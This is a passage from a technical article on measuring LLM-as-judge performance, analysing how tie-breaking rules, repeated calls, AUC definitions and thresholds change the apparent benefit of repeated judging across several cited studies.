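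Kwok and colleagues propose passing the closed model's reasoning to a second model that does reveal its probabilities. GPT-5.5 writes an analysis of both attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the task, the attempts and the analysis before scoring. The researchers report gains at every number of evaluations, but their accuracy figures count ties as errors. The half-credit column below is calculated from their accuracy and tie rates.

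| Evaluations | GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 alone, half credit for ties | GPT-5.5 analysis, Gemini score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The gain disappears when ties get half credit. The second model resolved the ties, but overall accuracy was no better than tossing a coin for each tied pair would have given, and the model had to read both attempts again. The method may still be useful where the size of the score matters, such as for setting a threshold, but this experiment gives no reason to use it for choosing between two attempts.

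A finer scale is cheaper to try. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, moving from a five-point to a ten-point scale reduced Llama 3 70B's ties from 42.5% to 27.1% of pairs. Its agreement with GPT-4's preferences, counting ties as half correct, rose from 71.4% to 74.8%. Qwen2.5 70B's ties also fell, from 51.8% to 44.2%, but its agreement went from 61.6% to 61.0%, so the extra distinctions it made were no better than chance.

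The evaluator can also make extra calls only for tied pairs, asking the judge directly which of the two answers is better. At GPT-5.5's tie rate of 10.9%, this adds about 11% to the number of calls. Repeating the original question is less promising, because 5% of GPT-5.5's pairs were still tied after sixteen evaluations. If the direct question does better than a coin toss on labeled ties, one call with this follow-up is a stronger rival to the repeated judge than one call alone, and it costs only slightly more.

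## Measuring the effect on top-1 accuracy

The rule for handling ties can change the measured benefit of repeated judging several-fold. The usual definition of top-1 accuracy doesn't cover questions on which two answers tie for the highest rating. A single call produces many of these ties and averaging eight calls produces few, so a rule that penalizes ties mainly lowers the measured accuracy of the single call.

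### Three rules for ties

Suppose t candidates share the judge's highest score on a question, with t = 1 when there is no tie. Top-1 accuracy is the average credit over all questions, and the credit for each question depends on the tie-breaking rule.

| Rule | Credit for one question |
|---|---|
| Strict | 1 if the right answer alone has the highest score, otherwise 0 |
| Random | 1/t if the right answer is among the t highest, otherwise 0 |
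| First-listed | 1 if the right answer comes first in the list among the t highest, otherwise 0 |

In the eight calls of the ticket example, the right answer, A, beat B five times, lost to it once and tied with it twice. The other two answers never came first or tied for first. Each call is also a single-pass judgment, so their average credit shows how well K = 1 would do on this question.

| Rule | Average single call | Mean of eight calls | Apparent gain |
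|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 62.5% | 100% | 37.5 points |
| Random | 75% | 100% | 25 points |
| First-listed, A before B | 87.5% | 100% | 12.5 points |
| First-listed, B before A | 62.5% | 100% | 37.5 points |

The judge's scores are identical in every row, yet the gain from repetition triples between the smallest figure and the largest.

Evaluators often use the first-listed rule by accident, because Python's `max` and NumPy's `argmax` both pick the first item when several tie for the largest value. If the test file lists the right answer before the wrong ones, a judge that gives every answer a 7 gets 100% accuracy under this rule, 25% under the random rule and 0% under the strict one. Shuffling the candidates makes the first-listed rule equivalent to the random rule on average.

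The random rule is right for best-of-N selection, because the system has to return some answer and can easily pick among tied answers at random. The evaluator should add up the fractions 1/t instead of simulating the random picks, which would only add noise. The strict rule makes sense where a tie is a failure, as when a training method learns from the difference between two rewards and gets no training signal when they are equal.

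*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Lail and Markham used, uses the random rule. A two-way tie that includes the right answer earns half a point, a three-way tie a third and a four-way tie a quarter. Malik and colleagues note that judges tend to give several of the four candidates the same rating. Lail and Markham used the strict rule instead of the random one, so their scores are lower than the benchmark's own method would give, especially for single calls.

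*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses the strict rule, and its results show how far below chance scores can fall as a result. The study took records of AI research agents at work, planted one error in a copy of each, and counted a judge as right only if it scored the original strictly higher. When judges scored each record separately, Qwen3-32B got 0% on the 140 pairs with reasoning errors, where a coin toss would get 50%. It is far more likely that Qwen gave both versions the same score, since they differ in a single step, than that it preferred the flawed copies. It failed to detect the errors in either case, but only a tie rate would show which happened. More calls might help if a judge detects a slight difference that is lost in rounding, but not if it prefers the flawed copy.

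### Eight calls on RewardBench 2

Lail and Markham's study is the most detailed published test of how repeated judging affects top-1 accuracy. They tested GPT-5.4, its smaller mini and nano versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges. Each judge wrote a short explanation before its rating.

| Judge | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 5 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
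| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

All three models got just over two thirds of their total accuracy gain from the first three calls. Nano, the weakest model, gained the most, at 19.1 points, and with eight calls it nearly matched a single call to GPT-5.4 at 0.4 times the cost. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 72.3% to 82.7%, and GPT-5.4 improved similarly. The 95% intervals are about two points either way, so sampling error cannot explain gains of this size.

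The gain appeared in every question category. For GPT-5.4 it was largest in mathematics (61.2% to 74.9%) and smallest in safety (87.3% to 92.1%), where there was less room to improve. Questions that test precise instructions, such as a ban on a certain letter, stayed hard, with accuracy rising from 34.0% to 44.7%.

These totals are not comparable with the benchmark's published scores, for which Malik and colleagues average six categories with equal weight. Lail and Markham leave out the Ties category, where questions have several right answers, and pool the remaining questions, so the three large categories count for more. An equal-weight average of their five categories would put GPT-5.4 at 65.8% with one call and 76.0% with eight. Both scores are about six points lower than the pooled totals, but the gain from one call to eight is nearly the same.

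Missing questions affect the scores even less. Lail and Markham report a test of 1,753 questions, but the counts in their results range from 1,705 to 1,763 because content filters blocked different prompts in different conditions. Restricting the comparison to the 1,710 questions shared by their four main sets of GPT-5.4 judgments changed the main scores by at most 0.2 points.

Temperature had almost no effect on the accuracy of a single call, which stayed between 71% and 73% at every setting, but it did affect the gain from repetition. Eight calls raised accuracy by 9.8 points at temperature 1 and by 4.6 points at temperature 0 (from 72.5% to 77.1%). The gain at temperature 0 is surprising because the calls should be nearly identical. Lail and Markham attribute it to the small rounding differences that keep these models from being fully deterministic.

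### How much of the gain comes from ties

GPT-5.4's tie rate fell from 20.4% to 4.5%, which may explain much of the gain under the strict rule. If the tie rate is the share of questions with a tie for first place, the only unknown in the rule's effect is the average credit a tie would earn under the random rule.

| Average credit per tie | One call | Eight calls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the strict rule) | 71.7% | 81.5% | 9.8 points |
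| 1/4 | 76.8% | 82.6% | 5.8 points |
| 1/3 | 78.5% | 83.0% | 4.5 points |
| 1/2 | 81.9% | 83.8% | 1.9 points |

A tie earns at most half a point, when it is between two candidates and one of them is the right answer. If every tie earned half a point, the gain from eight calls would shrink from 9.8 points to about 1.9. Picking at random from all four candidates would earn a quarter of a point on average, so ties should earn more than that unless the judge does worse than chance on tied questions. The true gain from repetition is therefore probably between 2 and 6 points, assuming a tie is worth the same after eight calls as after one.

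Lail and Markham could replace the range with an exact figure by rescoring their existing ratings, at no cost. Another free control is to add a small random decimal to every single-call rating. The decimal contains no information about quality, but under the strict rule it would raise GPT-5.4's single-call accuracy by 20.4 points times the average credit per tie, or as much as 10.2 points.

The gain at temperature 0 may arise in much the same way. Suppose two answers both get a 9 in seven calls, but in the eighth a rounding difference turns one of the 9s into an 8, so their averages no longer tie. If such differences broke two-way ties on 9.2% of questions and favored the right answer half the time, they would produce the whole 4.6-point gain without improving the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

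The second call produced 57% of GPT-5.4's gain from eight calls. Tie-breaking could explain this, and ordinary noise reduction would explain it equally well. The mean of two whole-number scores can fall on a half, which can break ties. A second call also removes half of the noise variance, which is 57% of what eight calls remove.

Adding a line of task-specific criteria to the prompt is less affected by this problem. At K = 8, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.5% to 83.6%, while the tie rate fell only from 4.5% to 3.2%. Counting each tie as half correct would still leave a gain of about 1.5 percentage points, down from 2.1. The longer prompt raised the cost from 5.0 to 5.3 times that of the single call.

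Ties also affect the comparison at nearly equal cost, in which eight calls to GPT-5.4 mini led one GPT-5.4 call by 7.5 points. With half a point per tie, the single GPT-5.4 call would reach 81.9%, and mini would need a tie rate of at least 5.4% after eight calls to match it. With a quarter of a point per tie, mini would still lead by more than two points. So the eight mini calls may be several points better than the single GPT-5.4 call, or no better. The expected score discussed in the previous section would be a stronger baseline than the single call, because it would use information to break the ties instead of breaking them at random.

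### The 13.5-point headline and its price

Lail and Markham's headline gain is larger still, at 13.5 points, but the two setups compared differ in model, prompt and number of calls. Haiku 4.5 scored 85.8% with added criteria and eight calls, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.3% with no criteria and one call. Haiku with eight calls and the plain prompt scored 84.8%, so the criteria account for one point. The other 12.5 points come from changing the model and repeating the call. The main results don't include a score for a single Haiku call, which would separate these two effects.

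Comparisons within one model are more informative. Criteria and eight calls together raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 11.9 points and Sonnet's by 11.1. Most of Sonnet's increase, 10.4 points, came from the eight calls alone. These figures all use the strict rule, so they have the same problem with ties.

The published costs are calculated as if the prompt is charged once for all eight replies. This is plausible for GPT-5.4. In a user's test posted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *N parameter for gpt5.1 producing n identical outputs?*, GPT-5.1 returned several poems for one request and the usage record counted the prompt once. However, newer models reject any request that sets the number of replies, even to one, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page.

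Claude can't return several replies to one request. Developers can call it through software written for OpenAI's models, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page requires the number of replies to be exactly 1. Eight verdicts therefore take eight requests, each of which includes a charge for the prompt. Prompt caching would seldom have helped, because Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide gives a minimum prompt length of 1,024 tokens for Sonnet 4.6 and 4,096 for Haiku 4.5, and the benchmark's examples average about 576 tokens.

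Lail and Markham put eight Sonnet calls at 5.1 times the cost of one GPT-5.4 call. But one Sonnet call cost 1.1 times as much, so eight separate calls would cost about 8.8 times as much. The published figure for eight Haiku calls is 1.3. If output made up the same share of Haiku's cost as of Sonnet's, the corrected figure would be about 2.2. Haiku would still be a bargain at that price, since its eight calls scored 3.3 points higher than eight GPT-5.4 calls for less than half the money. But the claim that eight Haiku calls cost only slightly more than one GPT-5.4 call would be wrong.

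The costs would be different for an evaluator repeating the test today. Anthropic has lowered the minimum prompt length for caching to 512 tokens for newer models such as Haiku 5.5, so an average RewardBench 2 prompt would just qualify. With a GPT model that rejects requests for several replies, eight short prompts would cost eight times as much as one.

### Good agreement overall, poor choices on each question

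Many evaluators check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted labels across all answers to all questions. This global correlation can be respectable while top-1 accuracy is close to chance. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured both on 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each question had four answers of fairly similar quality, three from Llama-3.3-70B and one from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 scored each answer once from 0 to 100 at temperature 0, and Landesberg broke ties at random.

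| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Global correlation with the reference scores | 0.47 |
| Correlation within questions | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers with tied scores | 66.5% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Share of the possible gain | 21.0% |

Picking at random would give a top-1 accuracy of about 25%. The last row shows the quality of the chosen answers on a scale where 0% is no better than a random pick and 100% means always choosing the best answer. Choosing a close second lowers this score only slightly, even though top-1 accuracy counts it as an error.

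The two correlations differ because some questions get good answers from every model and others get poor answers from every model. A judge earns a high global correlation by telling these questions apart, which is useless for choosing among four answers to the same question. Landesberg splits each set of scores into the average for the question and the answer's deviation from that average. Differences between questions made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's. The global correlation is then

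r = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19)

where r_between is the correlation between the question averages and r_within is the correlation between the deviations. With r_within at 0.27, the second term comes to 0.06. Only about an eighth of the 0.47 reflects any ability to tell answers to the same question apart.

In an extreme case, a judge might give all four answers to a question the same score, equal to the question's true average. Its global correlation would be √0.81, or 0.90, but its top-1 accuracy would be 25%, the level of random guessing.

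The size of this effect depends on the data. In a set of mathematics questions with answers labeled right or wrong, only 30% of the variance in the labels lay between questions, and the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30. Landesberg also tried five other judges on a sample of 500 Arena questions, and all had a lower correlation within questions than globally. The best of them, GPT-5.2, had a within-question correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4% of the possible gain. Evaluators who care about selection should still measure it directly, because a higher within-question correlation doesn't always mean better selection. GPT-4.1-mini had a higher one than Claude Sonnet 4 (0.47 against 0.42) but recovered less of the gain (43.6% against 47.7%).

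The choice of candidates matters as much as the choice of measure. Landesberg's candidates included a deliberately unhelpful answer to each question, which raised the global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the similar answers apart. On 300 questions from RewardBench 2, pointwise scores recovered 86.7% of the possible gain. Several of that benchmark's categories contain wrong answers from a model that was told to make errors or drift off topic, and these are probably easier to spot than the flaws in ordinary answers. Lail and Markham's accuracies may therefore be too optimistic for someone who samples four answers from one good model. When Landesberg tested exactly that case on 24 questions, the judge recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain.

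### Asking for a comparison instead of a score

If ties hide differences that the judge can detect, asking it directly which of two answers is better should recover some of those differences. Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Scoring the answers separately produced ties on 59.8% of the pairs, while comparing them directly produced ties on only 3.9%. The share of the possible gain that was achieved rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with direct comparison. The pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both figures.

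On 3,662 pairs, GPT-5's scores tied although the reference preferred one answer. Direct comparison named a winner on 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, far better than chance. GPT-5 could therefore detect differences that its scores on a 100-point scale did not show, partly because it used only about 20 of the available values.

With four candidates the advantage disappeared, at least in the test that counted tokens.

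| Judge and questions | Method | Share of the possible gain | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 questions | Four separate scores | 26.2% | 199,087 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 questions | All six comparisons | 12.3% | 478,549 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 questions | Four of the six comparisons | 14.5% | – |
| GPT-5, 40 questions | Four separate scores | 79.8% | 180,389 |
| GPT-5, 40 questions | All six comparisons | 68.6% | 370,950 |
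| GPT-5, 40 questions | Four of the six comparisons | 73.2% | – |

Comparing every pair took more than twice as many tokens as scoring and chose worse answers with both judges. Landesberg presents the version with four comparisons as using the same number of tokens as the four scores, but the token totals are inconsistent with this. At the average length of the six comparisons, four would take about 319,000 tokens with GPT-4.1-mini and 247,000 with GPT-5, which is 60% and 37% more than scoring used. With the same number of tokens as scoring, the judges could have made two or three comparisons per question. The error favors pairwise judging, which still did worse than scoring.

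These samples are too small to settle the question. GPT-5's pointwise scores recovered 79.8% of the possible gain on 40 questions, while the same model recovered 21.0% on 5,000, and Landesberg does not explain the difference. A larger analysis, which Landesberg calls exploratory, points the other way. On 3,741 questions with four candidates each, choosing by the available comparisons instead of the scores raised top-1 accuracy from 31.8% to 40.8%, though most questions had only one or two of the six possible comparisons.

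The reversal may occur because comparisons can also produce ties. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each has one win and there is no clear best answer. This can't happen with two candidates, so anyone choosing between scores and comparisons should test them with the number of candidates they plan to use and count the tokens.

### Fewer ties without many more right answers

Landesberg also ran a small test of repeated scoring, which contrasts with Lail and Markham's. The judge scored every answer to 500 questions five times. Averaging the scores cut the share of questions with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. On a sample of this size, that gain could be due to chance.

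The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. With ties on 99% of questions, breaking them at random could reach at most about 50%, and only if nearly every tie were between the best answer and one other. The 48.4% is also far above the 31.6% in the main test. This test probably counts any of several equally good answers as correct. The change in accuracy from one call to five is more informative than the accuracy at either.

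If Landesberg had used the strict rule, almost every question judged with a single call would have counted as an error, and the same five calls would have looked like an enormous improvement.

Landesberg used the recorded scores to simulate a procedure that kept most of the small gain with far fewer calls. The judge scores every answer once and stops if the leader is at least 10 points ahead on a 100-point scale. Otherwise it rescores only the top two, up to three scores each. This reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per question, compared with 51.4% for the full 20. The average was close to the maximum of 8 calls, so the procedure rarely stopped early. It saved calls mainly by not rescoring the two lowest-rated answers and by stopping at three scores for the others.

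Lail and Markham had less success when they gave an answer more calls to GPT-5.4 the more its ratings from mini varied. With an average of at most two GPT-5.4 calls per answer, this method scored 74.9% on about 340 held-out questions at 1.6 times the single-call cost. Eight plain calls to mini scored 79.2% at 1.2 times the cost. The variance of an answer's ratings is a poor guide because an answer can have very noisy ratings and still be far from first place. Extra calls can change the top-1 choice only when they go to answers close enough to overtake the leader.

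## Measuring the effect on AUC

AUC gives ties half credit by definition, so it doesn't require choosing a tie rule as top-1 accuracy does. Repeated judging can raise AUC by averaging out some of the noise between runs and by giving the scores more possible values. The finer scale may not require extra calls, because the expected score from a single pass can often provide it.

### Counting pairs

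With n₊ right answers and n₋ wrong ones, there are n₊ × n₋ pairs to compare, and

AUC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (n₊ × n₋)

In computing AUC, a pair counts as a win when the right answer scores higher than the wrong one. AUC has long been used in radiology, where Hanley and McNeil (1982) worked out its statistical properties.

Suppose a judge gives one yes-or-no verdict per answer, accepting 80% of right answers and rejecting 70% of wrong ones.

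| | Wrong answer rejected (70%) | Wrong answer accepted (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer accepted (80%) | Win, 56% of pairs | Tie, 24% |
| Right answer rejected (20%) | Tie, 14% | Loss, 6% |

AUC is 0.56 + 0.38/2 = 0.75, the average of the accuracy rates 0.8 and 0.7. AUC equals the average for any two accuracy rates a and b, because ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] simplifies to (a + b)/2.

Some papers leave ties out of the definition. *ChainUQ* (2026), for example, defines AUC as the probability that a correct response gets a higher score than an incorrect one. This doesn't matter for continuous scores, which almost never tie, but it matters a great deal for votes. Without credit for ties, a judge that flips a coin would have an AUC of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Flipping the coin eight times per answer would raise the AUC to 0.40, so repetition would appear to help even though the votes are random.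 Anyone comparing different values of K should check that the software gives ties half credit.

### More votes, finer scores

A score from one verdict can take two values, and a score from K votes can take K + 1. In the simplest case, the judge above accepts every right answer with probability 0.8 on each call and every wrong answer with probability 0.3.

| Score | Possible values | AUC |
|---|---|---|
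| One vote | 2 | 0.75 |
| Three votes | 4 | 0.90 |
| Eight votes | 9 | 0.98 |
| Probability of "yes", read once | Any | 1.00 |

As with expected scores, one call gives the exact probability in the last row only if the judge answers without reasoning first. Real judges also separate right and wrong answers less cleanly, so their AUC levels off below 1.

Vote counts can discard useful information even when several judges vote. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tested how well different scores separate correct decisions from incorrect ones within groups of items that received identical votes from a panel of judges. Scores based on the votes have an AUC of exactly 0.5 there because they are the same for every item in a group. Two standard uncertainty measures reached 0.61 and 0.62, and the paper's own method reached 0.69.

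*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measures AUC at several values of K, the number of answers sampled per question. Three open models answered questions from 17 tasks and stated their confidence in each answer. The paper compares this stated confidence with the vote share, the fraction of the K answers that agreed with the most common one.

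| Average AUC | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Vote share, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Vote share, 5 samples | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Vote share, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Outside mathematics, the vote share needed about five samples to match the AUC of a confidence number stated once. With two samples, the vote share can only be a half or one, which explains why it did poorly at first. Averaging the two measures over two samples gave a higher AUC than either measure alone over eight, at about a quarter of the cost.

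These models were rating their own answers, so the figures may not carry over to judges. The most common answer can also change as K grows, so the ratings in different rows are not all for the same answers. A study of judges can avoid this problem by fixing the answers before varying K.

### Less run noise

Run noise lowers AUC even when scores are continuous. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, and those of wrong answers follow another with the same standard deviation σ and a mean that is lower by δ. The difference between a random right answer's score and a random wrong answer's score is then also normal, with mean δ and variance 2σ². AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

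AUC = Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Averaging K calls divides only the run-noise part of σ² by K, as in the earlier variance formula. If δ and σ are both 1 for a single call and run noise makes up half the variance, then σ² becomes ½ + ½/K, and

AUC(K) = Φ(1 / √(1 + 1/K))

| K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Endless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
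| AUC | 0.760 | 0.793 | 0.814 | 0.827 | 0.834 | 0.841 |

Adding a second call achieves 40% of the possible gain in AUC, and using eight calls in total achieves over 80%. If run noise made up only a tenth of the variance, even an unlimited number of calls would raise AUC only from 0.760 to 0.772.

Coarse scoring can lower AUC as much as run noise does. If this judge gave a yes or no instead of a score, with the threshold halfway between the two class means, its sensitivity, specificity and AUC would all be Φ(0.5), or about 0.69. Replacing one yes-or-no verdict with one continuous score would therefore raise AUC by 7 points, as much as replacing one continuous score with the mean of eight. A comparison between a single verdict and the mean of eight scores combines the two gains, and both may be wrongly attributed to repetition.

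In *Gains in Accuracy from Replicated Readings of Diagnostic Images*, Metz and Shen (1992) split the variation in radiologists' ratings into differences among cases, among readers and among repeated readings by the same reader, then used this split to predict how much averaging ratings would improve accuracy. The predictions are exact only when ratings are normally distributed and readers are equally good, but averaging ratings on a coarse scale produced similar gains in simulations and in five radiologists' mammogram readings.

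In a later experiment, reported in *Observer variation and the performance accuracy gained by averaging ratings of abnormality*, six readers each rated 529 chest X-rays six times. On a rescaled version of AUC, averaging one reader's six ratings raised accuracy by 25%, while averaging one rating from each of the six readers raised it by 34%. Averaging all 36 ratings raised it by 48%. Six ratings from different readers helped more than six from one reader because averaging across readers also reduces the errors that each reader repeats.

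The formula can also be used to estimate the share of run noise from measured AUCs. The expected scores of Kwok and colleagues never tied, so their pairwise accuracy is in effect an AUC within tasks. It rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with sixteen. If the score differences were normally distributed, run noise made up about a quarter of their variance in a single evaluation, and unlimited evaluations would raise accuracy only to about 77.7%. These are rough estimates from 200 attempts, but they suggest that further evaluations would have improved accuracy too little to justify their cost.

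Pairwise judging shows a similar flattening. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini compare 1,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. In each round, they paired every paper with one other at random, and a statistical model turned the wins and losses into a ranking. They then measured how well the ranking separated the 366 accepted papers from the 634 rejected ones.

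| Rounds | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.652 | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.705 | 0.708 |

The last 20 of the 40 rounds raised AUC by 0.007 and cost about $60, out of a total of about $120. The early gains come partly from repetition and partly from new opponents, which give more information about where a paper belongs. The ceiling on AUC reflects both the judge's bias and the noise in human reviewers' decisions, which serve as the labels.

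### Pooled and within-question AUC

All the answers in a test can go into one AUC, or each question can have its own. The results can differ widely. In this invented example, the judge is three points more generous on question 2 than on question 1:

| | Right answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 6 | 5 and 4 |
| Question 2 | 9 | 8 and 7 |

The judge gives the right answer the highest score on both questions, so top-1 accuracy is 100% and the AUC within each question is 1. Pooling the answers gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer with a 9 scores higher than all four wrong answers, but the right answer with a 6 scores higher than only two, the 5 and the 4, so pooled AUC is 6/8, or 0.75. Subtracting three points from every score on question 2 would raise pooled AUC to 1 without changing which answer the judge picks. Rescaling all scores in the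 same way leaves every AUC unchanged.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite error. One question has nine right answers and one wrong one, all scored 1. Another has one right answer and nine wrong ones, all scored 0. Pooled AUC is 0.9, but AUC within each question is 0.5, so the scores are useless for choosing among a question's answers.

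In a large test, pooled AUC barely measures choices within questions directly. If 1,000 questions have equal numbers of right and wrong answers, only one right-wrong pair in 1,000 comes from a single question. This resembles the gap Landesberg found between correlations across all answers and correlations within questions. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap for certainty scores computed from a model's token probabilities as it answered. For all five models and all four ways of computing certainty, the scores were better at separating easy questions from hard ones than at separating right and wrong answers to the same question. With gpt-oss-20b, certainty was close to useless for separating answers to the same question.

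Pooling can also hide part of the benefit of repetition. In the normal example, half of the single-call variance was run noise. Suppose another 30% came from the judge being more generous on some questions than others, and the last 20% from everything else. This difference in generosity cancels when two answers to the same question are compared, so the within-question figures leave out the 30%.

| | K = 1 | K = 8 | Endless |
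|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUC | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Within-question AUC | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Making eight calls raises AUC by nearly 12 points within questions but by only 7 when questions are pooled. An evaluator who saw only the pooled AUC might stop repeating calls even though the repetition was helping with selection.

Evaluators should report both pooled and within-question AUC. Pooled AUC suits a filter or monitor that applies one threshold to every item, while within-question AUC suits best-of-N selection. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) introduced a within-question measure for a similar reason, since confidence scores can't help a weighted vote choose among answers to a question if the scores are all equal.

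Questions with only right or only wrong answers contain no pairs to compare, so an evaluator who reports a within-question AUC should say how many questions remain. The evaluator should also state whether the average weights each question equally, as Zhou and colleagues do, or each pair equally, which gives more weight to questions with many answers.

Even when it is computed within each question, AUC is not a substitute for top-1 accuracy. If each question has four answers and only one is right, a judge that always ranks the right answer second has an AUC of 0.67 and a top-1 accuracy of zero. A judge that ranks it first on half the questions and last on the other half has a lower AUC, 0.5, but a top-1 accuracy of 50%.

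### Thresholds that votes cannot reach

AUC averages over all possible thresholds, but a filter uses just one. Each threshold gives a pair of error rates, called an operating point. K yes-or-no votes allow only K useful operating points, so a single vote allows only one.

Suppose a judge monitors a live product for harmful conversations. For 99% of harmless conversations, it has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on each call. It flags the other 1% every time. With one call, the false-alarm rate is about 6%, and the only way to lower it is to flag nothing. Requiring three flags out of three lowers the rate to 1.01%. More votes can't lower it below 1%, so counting votes won't work for a team that can handle only one false alarm per 1,000 harmless conversations. A continuous score might help if the judge is less certain about the harmless conversations it always flags than about the harmful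 ones.

Higher AUC does not guarantee better results at a fixed threshold. Suppose a judge accepts each right answer with probability 0.9 and each wrong one with probability 0.7, and half of the answers are right.

| | One vote | At least two of three | Three of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 97.2% | 72.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70% | 78.4% | 34.3% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 56.3% | 55.4% | 68.0% |

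Three votes raise AUC from 0.60 to 0.71, but a majority rule makes the accepted answers slightly less accurate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives that majority voting hurts when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, and here the factors are 1.12 and 1.08. Requiring all three votes uses the extra information but rejects more correct answers.

The wording of the prompt also moves the operating point. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model judged competition proofs by a majority of five votes. With a general-purpose prompt, it accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18.3% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt, the figures were 87.1% and 57.6%. If a repeated judge and a single-pass scorer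 use different prompts, a difference in their error rates may arise only because one is stricter. Comparing them when both accept the same share of correct answers avoids this problem.

### Votes against a structured checker

Nie and colleagues compared repeated judging with a more structured method that uses the same number of tokens. In their setting, experts must review AI-written mathematical proofs, few of which are valid. A filter should reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting at most, say, 5% of the valid ones.

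Their method, OSVerify, has a model split a proof into parts and list possible errors in each. The model then judges every listed error several times, deciding whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any one error receives. The rival judge votes on the whole proof. These results are for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on Putnam100, a set of 50 valid and 58 invalid solutions to problems from a university competition:

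| Invalid solutions rejected | At most 5% of valid ones rejected | At most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 0% |
| 16 votes | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 77.9% |

The single verdict scores zero because its only operating point rejects too many valid solutions. Some of the gain from voting therefore comes from having thresholds to choose from. Nie and colleagues did not test whether the probability of "reject" from a single call would also have provided a choice of thresholds.

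If 10% of the solutions are valid, experts would read ten solutions for each valid one without a filter. At the 5% limit, they would read 6.8 with the 16-vote judge and 3.8 with OSVerify.

To compare the methods at equal budgets, Nie and colleagues varied the whole-proof judge from 1 to 64 votes. For OSVerify, they used from 1 to 16 votes per error and also varied how finely the model split the proof. At each budget, they plotted the best result from any setting within that budget. With about 128,000 tokens per solution and the 5% limit, voting rejected 24 of the 58 invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 50. A version with a specially trained error checker rejected 55, though the budget excludes training.

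Nie and colleagues chose the best settings and thresholds on the same solutions they used for scoring, and OSVerify had more combinations to choose from, so luck may have helped it more. The 5% limit also allows only two rejections among 50 valid solutions, so a single unusual proof can move the threshold. A best-setting curve can never fall, so it hides that 64 votes rejected one fewer invalid solution than 16 did. Luck is unlikely to explain a lead of 26 solutions out of 58, but the exact size of that lead is uncertain.

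A further test used 100 other valid solutions to set the thresholds. To be 90% confident of rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions in future, a threshold could reject at most one of the 100. The judge had voted to reject at least two of them in all 16 of its votes, so even a unanimous vote could not count as a rejection, and the judge rejected none of the 58 invalid solutions. OSVerify rejected 45 of them, along with two of the 50 valid ones. At a 10% limit, the judge rejected 17 of the invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 47.

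This test did not equalize token use, because OSVerify used 16 votes for every proposed error. More votes might have given the judge a usable threshold by separating valid solutions that it nearly always rejects from invalid ones that it always rejects, but the 64-vote results give little reason to expect a large improvement.

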